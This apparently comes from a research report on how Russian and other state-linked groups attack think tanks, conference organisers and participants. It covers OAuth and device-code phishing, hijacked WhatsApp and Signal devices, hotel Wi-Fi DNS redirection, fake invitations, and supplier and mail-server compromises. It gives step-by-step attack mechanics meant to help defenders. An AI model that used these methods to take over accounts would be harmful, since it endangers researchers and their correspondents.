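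UNC5976, another suspected Russian group, used a method that required no conversation with the victim. Its sites had domain names related to file sharing and showed a fake page of shared files. After a few seconds, a box appeared with a "Continue with Google" button, which led to Google's real sign-in page. Once the victim had signed in, Google redirected the browser to a cloud project belonging to the attackers, where a script extracted the token from the address. Many legitimate sites have the same button, and victims who check the address bar while signing in see Google's own address.

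A one-time code does not protect against either version, because the victim enters it on the real page. The remaining clue is usually on the same page, where Google names the application and lists the permissions it requests. A site that only shows a document does not need permission to read email.

### Linked devices on WhatsApp and Signal

WhatsApp lets users read their messages on a computer after they scan a QR code or enter a linking code on their phone. In May and June 2026, Storm-2945, the APT29 cluster behind the hotel attacks, set up pages that imitated WhatsApp and offered a secure call, chat or document. According to CyberInsider, the pages asked for the victim's phone number. The attackers then sent WhatsApp a real linking request and showed the victim the code it returned. Victims who followed the instructions added the attackers' device to their account.

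In this case the page was fake, but the code was genuine and the victim approved it in the real app. WhatsApp's text-message codes do not prevent this, because they protect against someone registering the number on a new phone, and linking a device does not require a text-message code. The victim's phone continues to work normally.

If the victim then chose the voice call, the page requested access to the camera and microphone, played a ringing sequence, and sent the attackers a recording of the victim waiting for an answer. Other choices led to a fake sign-in page for an encrypted chat or to a file whose contents Google could not determine.

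Signal has the same linking feature. Google reported in February 2025 that Russian groups were abusing it, mainly to read the messages of Ukrainian soldiers and officials. This method may be the most damaging of the five for a dialogue whose participants keep in touch through a group chat. Attackers can read the whole group's new messages after deceiving only one member. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attackers' computer is linked as one of that member's devices.

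### Google's findings of August 2026

Google's *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia* (20 August 2026) links UNC6293, Storm-2945 and UNC5976 to Russia with high confidence. Google has moderate confidence that UNC6293 and Storm-2945 obtain initial access for APT29. In June 2025, it had linked UNC6293 to APT29 with only low confidence. It does not link UNC5976 to APT29.

| Group | People and places targeted | Scale | Methods |
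|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6293 | Academics, critics of Russia and journalists | Usually fewer than five people at a time | App passwords, device codes, then OAuth |
| Storm-2945 | Academics, diplomats, nonprofits and researchers in Ukraine, Western Europe and the US | Some broader waves | App passwords, device codes, OAuth, WhatsApp linking and malware |
| UNC5976 | Military, aerospace, defence and NGOs, mainly in Ukraine and Armenia | At least 12 domains since March 2026 | Automated OAuth pages; a malicious Excel plugin |

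Roncone and Shields report that by late June 2025, in addition to app passwords, UNC6293 was using device codes against Microsoft 365 accounts, and by June 2026 it had added OAuth. In October 2025, however, its documents still contained screenshots from the June campaign, which showed the "ms.state.gov" label that Google and Citizen Lab had already published.

*Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp* (Paganini, 2026) describes Storm-2945 as less skilled and more prone to mistakes, but it sometimes tried several methods in the same month. When Google quickly flagged a page imitating the GLOBSEC security conference, the group put up a revised version within days and blamed "technical difficulties". In late May it sent American academics, diplomats and Russia researchers a supposed companion app for a summit. The app installed commercially available malware that copies saved passwords and session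 tokens from the browser, so the attackers did not need the victim to sign in to anything.

Google disrupted UNC5976's domains, as Bitdefender also reports, and the group began moving its pages to other hosting companies. Google can block pages on its own servers and lock Gmail accounts, but it has less power over pages hosted elsewhere that target Microsoft accounts. Google's figure of fewer than five people covers only the operations it saw, and nobody has published a total for the accounts these groups have taken over.

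The groups often targeted personal accounts. Google says this creates a "visibility gap", because an employer can monitor sign-ins to the accounts it runs but not to a researcher's own Gmail or WhatsApp. In many cases, the attackers probably also made first contact through encrypted messaging apps, where no company mail filter could inspect the message. App passwords add to the problem because personal Gmail users can still create them, although Google has been phasing them out for the older programs that connect to its business accounts.

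A participant's private account contains the same agenda and draft statement as the dialogue organiser's accounts. Even if the organiser secures its own accounts well, it may not be able to tell that someone has broken into the participant's.

These campaigns are good evidence of what Russian groups can do to a think tank researcher, but weak evidence that Russia is interested in AI policy, because their pretexts mostly concerned diplomacy, conferences and Ukraine. TA419, the group known to have pursued AI policy experts, relied on a fake page. It could adopt the other methods fairly easily, since they depend more on a plausible story than on technical skill. Citizen Lab expects other attackers to copy the use of app passwords.

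### Inside the account

Most intruders start by copying the victim's email. With an app password, they can set up an ordinary mail program to download it. In Microsoft 365, they can use Microsoft Graph, which lets other programs read mail and files. SC Media reports that Storm-2372 used Graph to search mailboxes for words such as "password", "credentials", "secret", "ministry" and "gov", and then exported the messages it found. These searches would turn up government business as well as login details for other accounts, which colleagues often email each other.

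A stolen session eventually expires, so attackers also use it to set up longer-lasting access. Storm-2372 used one kind of stolen token to register its own device in the victim organisation's Microsoft directory, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The registration let the attackers obtain further tokens. Since February 2026, Storm-2945 has done the same before collecting data from Microsoft 365.

Microsoft (2026) has tracked other intrusions since May 2026 in which attackers added their own sign-in methods to the victim's account, then downloaded files from SharePoint and OneDrive and collected email, apparently by automated means. In another campaign, attackers used adverts and manipulated search results to lead victims to fake sign-in pages, and Microsoft saw them change the password and second factor on a small number of accounts. Changing both keeps the attackers in after the token expires,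 but it also locks out the owner, who will notice. An intelligence service that wants to keep reading the mail would probably prefer to add a device or a sign-in method and leave the password alone.

Finally, intruders write to the victim's contacts. A message from the victim's real account passes every check on the sender's address and can continue an existing conversation. In a campaign against energy companies, Microsoft found attackers using one stolen account to phish people inside and outside the organisation. The attackers also created inbox rules, which sort or delete incoming mail automatically, so that the owner would not notice. A convener's account would be particularly useful for this because participants expect it to send documents, registration forms and meeting links.

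Coldriver, the group behind River of Phish, has used one compromised account to help it break into other organisations. Google now calls the group Cold Relic. *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how it took control of an administrator's account at a US organisation in late 2025, downloaded the entire cloud drive and the staff directories, and searched for passwords and personnel records. It then used the stolen data to help it compromise a second organisation. Google's *COLD RELIC* (2026) describes a series of linked intrusions that followed this pattern.

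### Whether a new password ends the access

People who suspect a break-in usually change their password first. This may not remove the intruder, because after most of these attacks the intruder is no longer using the password, and in several the intruder never had it.

| Method | Is the sign-in page genuine? | What the attacker has afterwards | Does a new password end the access? |
|---|---|---|---|
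| Adversary-in-the-middle page | No | The password and a session token | Not reliably |
| Device code phishing | Yes | Tokens, and sometimes a registered device | Not reliably |
| App password | Yes | A separate password for the mailbox | Yes, on a Google account |
| OAuth permission or "verification code" | Yes | A token with the permissions the victim granted | On a Google account, only if they include Gmail |
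| Linked WhatsApp or Signal device | No, but the linking code is | A device that receives the messages | No |

According to Google's help pages, changing the main password cancels every app password. Google tells developers that a new password also cancels any OAuth token that covers Gmail, so a token that covers only stored files can continue to work. On WhatsApp and Signal, the owner has to find the unknown device in the list of linked devices and remove it.

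Microsoft told the energy companies that resetting passwords was not enough and they also had to end all active sessions and delete the attackers' inbox rules. The US organisation that Coldriver broke into changed its passwords and reset its users' sessions, but the hackers still found ways back in. They stayed for several months, reading email through third-party applications, and continued to target people after losing access to the network.

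## Fake invitations, hotel networks and surveillance at meetings

A meeting gathers people whom an intelligence service would otherwise have to approach one by one. For a few days they stay in the same hotels and use the same Wi-Fi, usually on the laptops and phones that hold their other work. In the weeks beforehand, they expect messages from strangers about visas, flights, panels and dinners. They also have to register, so a page that asks for an employer, a phone number and a sign-in does not seem odd. Device code and OAuth phishing work well here because participants who have already filled in several forms will probably fill in another.

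Some attackers break into the organiser's accounts and use them to write to participants. Others attack participants directly, for instance through the hotel's network. The easiest approach is to send fake invitations in the event's name, often to people the organiser never invited. The organiser then finds no trace of the attack in its own logs and has no list of the people it should warn.

### Invitations that the organisers never sent

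Microsoft's *Cyberattacks target international conference attendees* (2020) describes how Phosphorus, an Iranian group, sent fake invitations for two events to more than 100 people, including former officials, academics and NGO leaders. One was the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of heads of state, ministers and security experts. The other was the 2020 summit in Saudi Arabia of Think 20, which prepares policy ideas for the G20. According to CyberScoop, the invitations contained PDFs with links to pages that collected passwords.

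Both events were real, so a recipient who looked them up would have found nothing wrong. The weak point was the sender's address, since all six addresses that Microsoft published were free Outlook, Hotmail or Gmail accounts with names such as "munichconference", whereas the Munich conference has its own domain. The attackers wrote in nearly perfect English and offered remote sessions to people who were afraid to travel during the pandemic. The remote option may also have made recipients less likely to contact the real organisers, since someone attending from home needs no hotel or visa.

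Phosphorus got into the accounts of several victims, including former ambassadors. Former ambassadors have usually lost access to government systems but may still exchange views with serving colleagues, often from private accounts. Microsoft alerted the organisers, who warned their attendees. It also recommended two-factor authentication, which it said would stop most attacks of this kind, but the Russian groups that imitated conferences in 2025 and 2026 had ways around it.

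Some fake invitations fail because recipients check with the supposed host. On 8 April 2025, someone posing as Vassilis Maragos, the EU's ambassador to Armenia, wrote to dozens of Armenian NGOs on Signal and invited them to a video conference. CyberHUB-AM's *EU Delegation Impersonated in Targeted Attack Against Armenian NGOs* (2025) reports that several recipients found the message unusual and contacted the EU delegation, and that their warning defeated the attack. That spring, the Russia-affiliated group Void Blizzard sent phishing emails impersonating a European defence summit, according to Apostol's *Russia-Affiliated Void Blizzard Impersonates European Defense & Security Summit in Phishing Emails* (2025). The group also breaks into organisations with passwords bought from criminals.

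Unlike these events, a private AI dialogue may have no public website or programme, so a person who receives a false invitation can't check it by searching. But attackers must either learn that the dialogue exists before they can imitate it or invent one, as TA419 did with its advisory committee.

### The GLOBSEC form

In May 2026 Storm-2945, the APT29 cluster behind the hotel attacks, imitated GLOBSEC, a security forum that began in Slovakia. Paganini describes a web page with a detailed registration form that asked visitors to choose a wine for a fictional dinner. The page then showed them a device code to enter on Microsoft's site.

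The wine list took the attackers almost no effort to add, and few people would expect one on a phishing page. The code appeared after the visitor had answered a series of harmless questions, so it could easily be mistaken for another step in the registration. The answers may also have helped the attackers write a more convincing message to anyone who stopped before entering the code.

APT29 had used wine in its lures before. ITPro's *Russian hackers tried to lure diplomats with wine tasting* describes a campaign that began in January 2025, in which the group posed as a European foreign ministry and invited diplomats to a tasting.

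The GLOBSEC form also referred to an "Embassy security policy", although GLOBSEC is not an embassy. The attackers had reused an earlier form and did not change this line. Text from another event is a useful warning sign even when the English has no mistakes.

### Inside the organiser's accounts in Belgrade

In November 2025 the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy, the Serbian think tank that holds the Belgrade Security Conference, announced that hackers had taken over some of its accounts. According to its *BCSP Targeted by State-Sponsored Cyber Attack* (2025), several of the conference's partners received messages from unknown foreign numbers in October. The senders posed as the think tank's staff and said that a colleague would soon send conference materials. Shortly afterwards, the partners received emails from a genuine account that the attackers had taken over. The partners were by then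 expecting the emails, and the genuine address made the earlier messages believable.

Kaňuchová (2026), in *Hybrid War Over Our Own Democracy and Sovereignty*, reports that, according to a forensic analysis, the intruders first entered the think tank's systems in September 2024, about a year before the messages to partners. They first signed in as ordinary users, then gained control of the servers, passwords and archives, and finally followed the staff's correspondence. They accessed emails more than 28,000 times over nearly a month.

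One of the attackers' main ways in was a Signal message to the think tank's director, Igor Bandović, in the summer of 2025. The sender claimed to be Sergei Tikhanovsky, a Belarusian opposition politician, and proposed a video call about politics in south-eastern Europe. Bandović asked who had passed on his contact details, and the sender named a colleague from Romania. Bandović told Radio Free Europe, whose account Vreme carried, that the message "did not look suspicious in any way". At the agreed time he copied the link for the call into his browser. No call began, but the attackers gained access to almost all of the staff's communication.

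Bandović's question was sensible, but he asked the impostor. A message to the colleague in Romania would probably have exposed the deception because, according to Kaňuchová, the partner organisation had never given Bandović's details to Tikhanovsky.

In December 2025, the American security company Volexity described the attacks on participants in the Belgrade conference. Paubox's *European security events exploited in Russian phishing campaigns*, citing another outlet, reports that in one case the attackers continued a real email conversation about the conference and added a Microsoft authorisation link, which eventually gave them access. A participant already discussing the conference in that thread had little reason to examine the next message.

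The group also made fake registration sites for the Belgrade conference and the Brussels Indo-Pacific Dialogue. Cyber Security News' *Russian Hackers Spoof European Events in Targeted Phishing Attacks* explains that the attackers first built trust by email, WhatsApp or Signal, often using accounts they had stolen from real people in policy or academic networks. They then sent targets to a site that asked for a "corporate email" and redirected them to a genuine Microsoft sign-in page. They told some targets to finish registering by pasting the full web address, which contained the access code, into the chat, a method UNC6293 later used too.

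Afterwards the attackers often registered a new device on the victim's Microsoft account under the name of a device the victim already owned, so someone checking the list would have seen nothing unfamiliar. Sign-in records sometimes exposed the attackers, for example by showing that a device with "iPhone" in its name was running Android.

It is unclear how many participants lost their accounts. Srđan Cvijić, who chairs the think tank's international advisory committee, told Kaňuchová that the attackers tried to get into conference speakers' systems and failed. But an organiser only hears about attempts that someone notices, and the case Paubox describes suggests that at least one link worked.

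The attribution is also unsettled. Microsoft told the think tank that the intruder was Forest Blizzard, also known as APT28, which is part of Russian military intelligence (the GRU). The forensic analysis also found APT29, with one group quietly reading mail while the other took over accounts and made the fake conference site. Volexity calls the group behind the imitated events UTA0355, and it is unclear whether this is one of the other two. The think tank also cites more than 10,000 attack attempts on its conference website as evidence of coordinated pressure, but this is weak evidence because automated scanners probe almost every public website.

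Cvijić worries most about what the correspondence reveals, including internal disagreements, donors and private matters some staff discussed from work accounts. He suspects Russia may share the material with the Serbian government, but presents this as a question and offers no proof. Other Serbian civil society groups and media outlets received warnings of state-sponsored attacks the same autumn. Most of them could not afford a forensic investigation, so they may never learn what the intruders read.

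### How the hotel Wi-Fi attacks work

Travelling participants often depend on a network that neither they nor the organiser controls. Microsoft dates the attacks on hotel Wi-Fi that it calls CaptiveCrunch to early May 2026. The security company ReliaQuest published the first public report in July. *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* (Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues, 2026) reports compromised equipment in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia. Most of it belonged to hotels, but some was at conference centres and other shared venues.

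The attackers take advantage of the captive portal, the page that a hotel shows before it lets a guest onto its Wi-Fi. When Windows notices that a network is holding back internet access, it offers to open the browser at an unencrypted web address. The network is supposed to intercept that request and send the guest to the portal, as text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2026) explains. Guests therefore expect the network to take them to a page they didn't ask for. An attack goes through these steps:

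1. The attackers obtain administrator access to the equipment or service that runs the guest Wi-Fi.
2. They change its DNS settings. DNS is the directory that turns a name such as microsoft.com into the numerical address of a server, and a laptop normally trusts the directory of the network it has joined.
3. A guest connects, and the laptop asks for the address of a familiar site. The network answers with the address of the attackers' server, and the laptop goes there.
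4. The guest sees a fake update or a fake Microsoft sign-in page. Since 16 July, some guests have instead seen a request to enter a device code on Microsoft's real site.

The attackers can't pass off their server as microsoft.com without triggering a certificate warning in the browser, so they registered names such as "ms365-live" and "m365-owa" for their own pages. Choosing another DNS provider in the laptop's settings does not prevent the redirection. In one example from ReliaQuest, a laptop sent an unencrypted request to Google's public DNS service, and the hotel's equipment forged the reply. A VPN that carries all of a device's traffic prevents the redirection.

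The fake updates depend on persuading guests to install the malware themselves. A page displays a message that a check or an automatic repair has failed, with instructions to open a command window and run the code supplied. While the program installs itself, it shows a progress screen with a message such as "Working on updates". A traveller who has just had trouble getting online might well believe the computer needs a repair.

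One of the programs, CornFlake, records keystrokes, takes screenshots and copies documents, up to 1,000 files or 500 megabytes at a time. It also searches USB sticks when someone plugs them in, and can switch on the microphone and webcam. Recording could do particular harm at a meeting under the Chatham House Rule, because an infected laptop could capture who said what. Microsoft reports that the malware can do this, but doesn't report anyone using it to record a meeting. A second program, ChocoShell, takes saved passwords and session tokens. Some of the fake pages also have instructions for Android phones.

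The device code version requires no malware. Microsoft considers the technique familiar, but thinks guests may find a code request more legitimate when it appears while they are joining a hotel network. They have received no email or message from a stranger that might have made them cautious.

### Who the hotel attackers were looking for

ReliaQuest found that the compromised equipment answered every DNS request from guests with the attackers' address. It saw traffic from companies in finance, law, health care, energy and retail, and concluded that the attackers were targeting business travellers in general.

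Anthropic, which found the group using its Claude models, reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the attackers compromised at least three companies that operate hotel guest Wi-Fi. They also stole guest information from hotel management systems and combined it with data from guests' devices to decide whom to target. They were particularly interested in people associated with Ukraine, including government officials and drone manufacturers.

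The attackers could therefore have redirected an AI researcher in one of these hotels without having any interest in that person. But hotel records often show who paid for a room or which conference a guest is attending. If an organiser books a block of rooms in the name of an AI dialogue, anyone who steals the hotel's records may be able to identify most of the participants.

ReliaQuest first noted that the hotel attacks resembled those of APT28, which had earlier changed the DNS settings of home and small-office routers. It did not attribute the hotel attacks to that group because the servers and domains were different and redirecting every request seemed careless compared with the router attacks. The Record's *Russian hackers hijack hotel Wi-Fi networks to spy on travelers, Microsoft says* contrasts this with Microsoft's conclusion, eight days later, that the attackers belonged to APT29.

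Google's evidence supports Microsoft's findings. Google had been tracking the group's fake Microsoft domains since April, and by mid-July it saw captive portals at hotels and conference centres sending guests to them. According to Paganini, the network addresses behind those domains also connect the hotel attacks to the false GLOBSEC invitation. Shared infrastructure is stronger evidence of a connection than a similar technique, which any group can copy. It also means one group attacked people both before they travelled and after they arrived.

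### How the attackers entered the networks

None of the companies has explained how the attackers first got in. ReliaQuest suggests that they found management pages exposed to the internet and used weak or reused administrator passwords. It has only low-to-medium confidence in this, because it could not examine the individual devices closely enough. Microsoft says it is still investigating. It has noticed similar equipment and management systems at many of the affected venues, so the attackers may have had access to a service that several venues share.

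Anthropic's finding fits that explanation. The attackers used administrator credentials at the Wi-Fi companies to change the DNS records, but Anthropic does not say how they obtained those credentials. If most of the access came through suppliers, a hotel could have been affected without making any mistake, and its manager could have told an organiser in good faith that the Wi-Fi was safe when it was not.

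ITPro's *Public Wi-Fi hotspots in hotels and conference centres pose remote access risk* describes a flaw that researchers found in this kind of equipment in 2015. It affected one manufacturer's devices on 277 networks at hotels, conference centres and data centres, and allowed an attacker to read and change files on the device without a password. The researchers compared the danger to DarkHotel, an earlier series of attacks on hotel guests. There is no evidence that Storm-2945 used a flaw of this kind.

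The reports also leave out the names of the affected venues and the number of guests who installed the malware or gave away access to their accounts. Nobody has publicly connected a compromised network to a meeting on AI.

### Earlier operations at conferences and summits

Before 2026, the best-documented attacks on hotel Wi-Fi involved officers who travelled to the venue. A US indictment made public in October 2018 accuses GRU officers of attacking anti-doping organisations, which had exposed Russia's state-run doping programme. Two of them allegedly flew to Lausanne in September 2016, when the World Anti-Doping Agency was holding a conference there, and broke into the Wi-Fi of a hotel hosting it. From there they broke into the laptop of a senior official of the Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport. Colleagues then used the official's credentials to enter the centre's network in Canada.

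According to the US Justice Department, the GRU sent such teams when remote hacking failed or did not give it enough access. In April 2018, four officers travelled to The Hague to attack the Wi-Fi of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. They parked a hire car next to its headquarters with an antenna and other equipment in the boot. Dutch military intelligence caught them in the act and expelled them. Data on the equipment they left behind showed it had previously connected to hotel Wi-Fi in Lausanne and Kuala Lumpur. The accused have never stood trial, but the seized equipment makes the evidence unusually strong.

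The Hague operation ended with four Russian officers exposed and a diplomatic scandal. An intelligence service would be unlikely to take that risk for a small meeting of AI researchers. The attackers behind CaptiveCrunch achieved something similar remotely and without choosing a meeting in advance, so a small meeting can now be affected because its hotel uses a compromised supplier.

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported in June 2015 that a spying program called Duqu 2.0 had infected computers at venues for the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. The company found the program while investigating an intrusion into its own network. The attackers had carried out a similar operation around the 70th anniversary of the liberation of Auschwitz, which several heads of state attended. Kaspersky did not name a government, but press reports pointed to Israel, which was not at the talks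 and strongly opposed the deal. Israeli officials denied involvement.

The host of a meeting can also spy on its delegates. In June 2013 *The Guardian* published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, about two G20 meetings in London in 2009. They show that the British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, set up internet cafés for delegates and used them to intercept emails and record keystrokes. It also broke into delegates' BlackBerry phones and gave 45 analysts live information about who was calling whom. Its targets included the finance minister of Turkey, a NATO ally, because it wanted to establish his position on the agreements from the earlier meeting.

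The keystroke recordings contained passwords, and GCHQ noted in the documents that it could use these to keep spying on delegates after the conference.

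## Break-ins through mail servers, software and suppliers

The attacks on conference staff and participants mostly depended on someone entering a code, opening a link or installing a program. State-linked groups also attack the equipment and companies that a nonprofit relies on, such as its mail server, a researcher's home router or the maker of its software. Even careful staff may then see little or no sign of the attack. Small nonprofits struggle to prevent these attacks because they often have nobody whose job is to look after servers, and they cannot inspect their suppliers.

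### One think tank, three break-ins

*Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020), a report by the security company Volexity, describes the best-documented case, three break-ins at an unnamed American think tank in late 2019 and 2020. The attackers, whom Volexity called Dark Halo, mainly wanted the email of a few executives, policy experts and IT staff. IT staff's email can show what the defenders have found and when they plan to act. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that attackers in the same wider campaign targeted the mailboxes of IT staff and of people investigating the intrusions. CISA therefore told affected organisations to discuss the clean-up through a separate channel.

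In its first investigation, Volexity found several backdoors (hidden programs that let an intruder return) and other tools that the group had used to stay in the network unnoticed for several years. Volexity removed the hackers, but they came back through a flaw in the think tank's Microsoft Exchange email server. Longreads' *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever* (2023), an excerpt from an article by Kim Zetter, attributes the return to a backdoor that the hackers had planted three years earlier and never used. "We shut down one door, and they quickly went to the other," said Steven Adair, Volexity's president. Both explanations for the return may be true, since the group evidently kept spare ways in.

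The think tank protected its mailboxes with two-factor authentication from the company Duo, but Volexity saw the attackers open one through webmail with only a username and password. The mail server's records showed no request for a second factor, and Duo's records showed no sign-in attempt. The attackers had copied a secret key that the webmail server stored for its connection with Duo. They could use this key to calculate the contents of a cookie, a small piece of data in the browser, that marked the user as having already passed Duo's check.

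A stronger second factor would probably not have helped, because the server never prompted for one. Volexity stresses that Duo's product was not at fault, and advises organisations to replace every such key and every password after a break-in. It also advises against new passwords that resemble the old ones, such as "Summer2020!" after "Spring2020!".

The group's last known route into the think tank, in June and July 2020, was Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Hackers had broken into Orion's maker, SolarWinds, and hidden a backdoor in an update that carried the company's genuine digital signature. Orion normally has administrator access to much of a network, which made it an ideal place for a backdoor. The update exposed thousands of customers, including several US government departments and Microsoft. The attackers pursued the think tank, though CISA notes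 that they did not pursue every organisation that had the backdoor.

Once inside, the attackers exported the mail that selected people had received since 1 March. They may have ignored older mail because they already had it. They packed the exported mail into password-protected archives named as image files, downloaded these from the think tank's webmail server, and then deleted the records of the export. They also authorised their own devices to synchronise with several mailboxes.

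Volexity already knew this group and this network, and it suspected the SolarWinds server at the time. But it could not establish how the attackers had used the server, partly because several restarts had erased evidence from the machines' memory. It therefore could not trace the problem to SolarWinds and did not report it to the company. The explanation came only in December, when FireEye, another security company, published *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020).

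Volexity also found no hint of where the attackers came from. The US government attributed the SolarWinds campaign to Russia's SVR in April 2021. In May 2022 FireEye's researchers, who had tracked the group under their own name for it, merged it into APT29.

A small AI policy group is unlikely to use Orion, which is meant for larger networks. The attackers' persistence is more relevant. They returned twice to an organisation that had hired professionals to remove them, so one clean-up may not be enough for a nonprofit whose mail interests an intelligence service.

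### USAID's mailing account

The same group exploited another supplier on 25 May 2021, sending emails through Constant Contact, a mass-mailing service. The emails appeared to come from USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency, according to Microsoft's *New sophisticated email-based attack from NOBELIUM* (2021). NOBELIUM was Microsoft's name for the group at the time. Constant Contact said someone had used a customer's login details, according to SiliconANGLE (2021). At least a quarter of the organisations that received the emails worked in international development, humanitarian aid or human rights, and their staff would have good reason to open an alert from USAID.

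The emails displayed a usaid.gov address but were sent from a Constant Contact address, as is normal for a newsletter. The link led to Constant Contact's real website, which then redirected the reader to the attackers' server. There the reader received a file containing a decoy document and a hidden program that could give the attackers lasting access to the computer. The attack still depended on recipients making the mistake of clicking the link and opening the file, but a filter or a cautious reader checking the link would have seen that it went to a well-known company.

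The group tried to reach about 3,000 accounts at more than 150 organisations, but the number of infected computers was probably far lower. Automated filters blocked most of the emails because there were so many of them, although some of the earlier ones may have got through. The group had been preparing since January, when it sent emails that only recorded who clicked. If it had then written to just thirty well-chosen people, the filters might not have blocked the emails.

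Many nonprofits send newsletters and conference invitations through bulk-email services. Anyone who controls an organisation's account with one of these services can usually download the contact list and write to everyone on it in the organisation's name. A meeting organiser that has secured its mailboxes may have been less careful with a mailing account it uses four times a year.

### Emails that steal mail when someone reads them

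In July 2026, security agencies from 16 countries warned of attacks on Zimbra, a mail system that many organisations run on their own servers. *Russian State-Supported Cyber Actors Conduct Phishing Campaign Targeting Users of Zimbra* (2026), hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), attributes the attacks to Laundry Bear. Laundry Bear is the Dutch intelligence services' name for Void Blizzard, the group that imitated a European defence summit in 2025. The group's targets included NGOs, the media and education as well as governments and defence companies.

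The fake summit page worked only if the victim signed in. In the Zimbra attack, the victim only had to view an email in a vulnerable version of the webmail page. The message contained hidden code, which the browser ran as though it were part of Zimbra. As the victim had already signed in, the code could do almost anything the victim could. It attempted to:

- copy the last 90 days of email, leaving out the junk folder;
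- copy the organisation's address book, by searching for every possible pair of characters;
- collect the account's backup codes for two-factor authentication;
- create an application passcode, which is Zimbra's version of the app passwords that Keir Giles gave to his attackers, and turn on access for the mail programs that use it.

The code also put a sign-in form outside the visible part of the page and waited five seconds for the victim's password manager to fill it in. Because the page's address was genuine, the password manager's address check would not prevent this.

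Laundry Bear began using the flaw in or around July 2025, and Zimbra's maker released a fix in November, so even fully updated servers were exposed for about four months. Later victims had not installed the fix, and the agencies say the attacks were still succeeding in July 2026. From at least November 2025, the group sent the emails from accounts it had already taken over, so a message could come from someone the victim knew.

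The agencies consider it almost certain that the Russian government backs the group. They point to its secrecy, its persistence and the absence of any attempt to extort money, which would be weak evidence on their own. But they also describe the software on the attackers' own servers in detail, so they probably saw more than the victims could. They found signs that the group had used AI to write that software, which was fairly simple, and concluded that the group probably lacked advanced technical knowledge. If they are right, a small organisation with its own mail server has to worry about less skilled state-backed groups as well as the most capable intelligence services.

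### Routers in homes and small offices

A nonprofit's researchers often work from home, using routers their employer has never seen. Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026) describes how Forest Blizzard, the Russian military intelligence group also known as APT28, has exploited small office and home office (SOHO) routers on a large scale since at least August 2025. The attackers changed the routers' DNS settings, as a different Russian group later did with hotel Wi-Fi. A router passes these settings to every laptop and phone that joins its network, so the attackers did not need to install anything on those devices.

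For most requests, the attackers' DNS servers gave the correct address, so the internet worked normally while the attackers saw which sites people on the network looked up. According to the Justice Department, the group took over routers indiscriminately, then used an automated filter to pick out the requests that interested it. For selected targets, the servers gave a false address for services such as Outlook on the web. The victim's computer then connected to the attackers' server, which relayed the traffic and copied passwords, emails and session tokens.

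This last step did require a mistake by the user. The browser displayed a certificate warning, and Microsoft says the attackers could read the traffic only if the user ignored it. Lumen, an internet infrastructure company that also investigated the campaign, likewise reports that the attackers collected data if the user clicked through the warning, although it describes the attack as requiring no user interaction.

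Krebs on Security (2026), a news site, wrote that the campaign had caught more than 18,000 routers. This is the most widely reported number, but it is inexact because it comes from Lumen's count of internet addresses. In the month from 12 December 2025, more than 290,000 addresses contacted the attackers' DNS servers at least once, about 40,000 did so at least five times, and 18,000 did so at least ten times. Lumen calls the last group "moderate-confidence" victims. Internet providers often reassign addresses, so one router can appear under several in a month, and the real number of routers could be well below 18,000. It could also be higher if some infected routers sent few requests that Lumen could see.

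Microsoft used its own data and a different measure, counting more than 200 organisations and 5,000 consumer devices affected by the attackers' DNS servers. It says the group targeted only a subset of them for interception. Neither company's figure therefore shows how many people had their email read. The known victims of interception were mainly government bodies and customers of email and hosting companies, and neither company singles out think tanks or nonprofits.

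In April 2026 the FBI, with a court's permission, sent commands to affected routers in the United States that restored their DNS settings and blocked the attackers' way back in. Owners can accidentally undo this repair by resetting the router to its factory settings. The operation did not cover routers in other countries, where many participants in an international dialogue live.

### Running a mail server or using a large provider

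The think tank and the Zimbra victims depended on mail servers that someone had to maintain. An organisation that runs its own mail server has to install security updates within days, keep and review its logs, and protect keys like the one Dark Halo stole. A nonprofit of ten people rarely has anyone with time for this. If it uses Google or Microsoft instead, the provider does nearly all the maintenance, but a failure at the provider can expose a huge number of customers at once.

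In May 2023, a group called Storm-0558 began reading email in Microsoft's cloud. The group was affiliated with the Chinese government, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft used to certify session tokens as genuine. With the key, the group could make its own tokens and open accounts without a password, a second factor or any contact with the owner.

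Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire it in March 2021, but did not. A separate flaw let tokens signed with the key open business and government accounts too. The board concluded that the group could have entered almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. The group is known to have entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, some belonging to former US officials.

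The hacked mailboxes included those of the US ambassador in Beijing, the commerce secretary and staff preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing, so the breach is relevant to anyone who organises talks with China. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had previously seen the same group target think tanks.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft. It had paid for a log that records when someone opens messages in a mailbox, and had written its own alert for unusual activity. Other victims had no such log. SC Media reported that Adair wrote on Twitter that Volexity had helped one organisation Microsoft had warned, but could find no trace of the intrusion because the organisation had a cheaper licence. The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. When the board finished its review,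 Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

A large provider is probably still the safer choice for a small nonprofit. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. After the State Department raised the alarm, Microsoft began notifying victims within days and soon invalidated the key for every customer. Dark Halo stayed in the think tank's network for several years, and the think tank had to pay for its own investigations. Two cases are too few to settle the question, but one would expect this difference between an organisation with a large security team and one with none. Breaking in through the provider also does not seem easy, since Storm-0558 went back to phishing the same mailboxes almost immediately after it lost the key.

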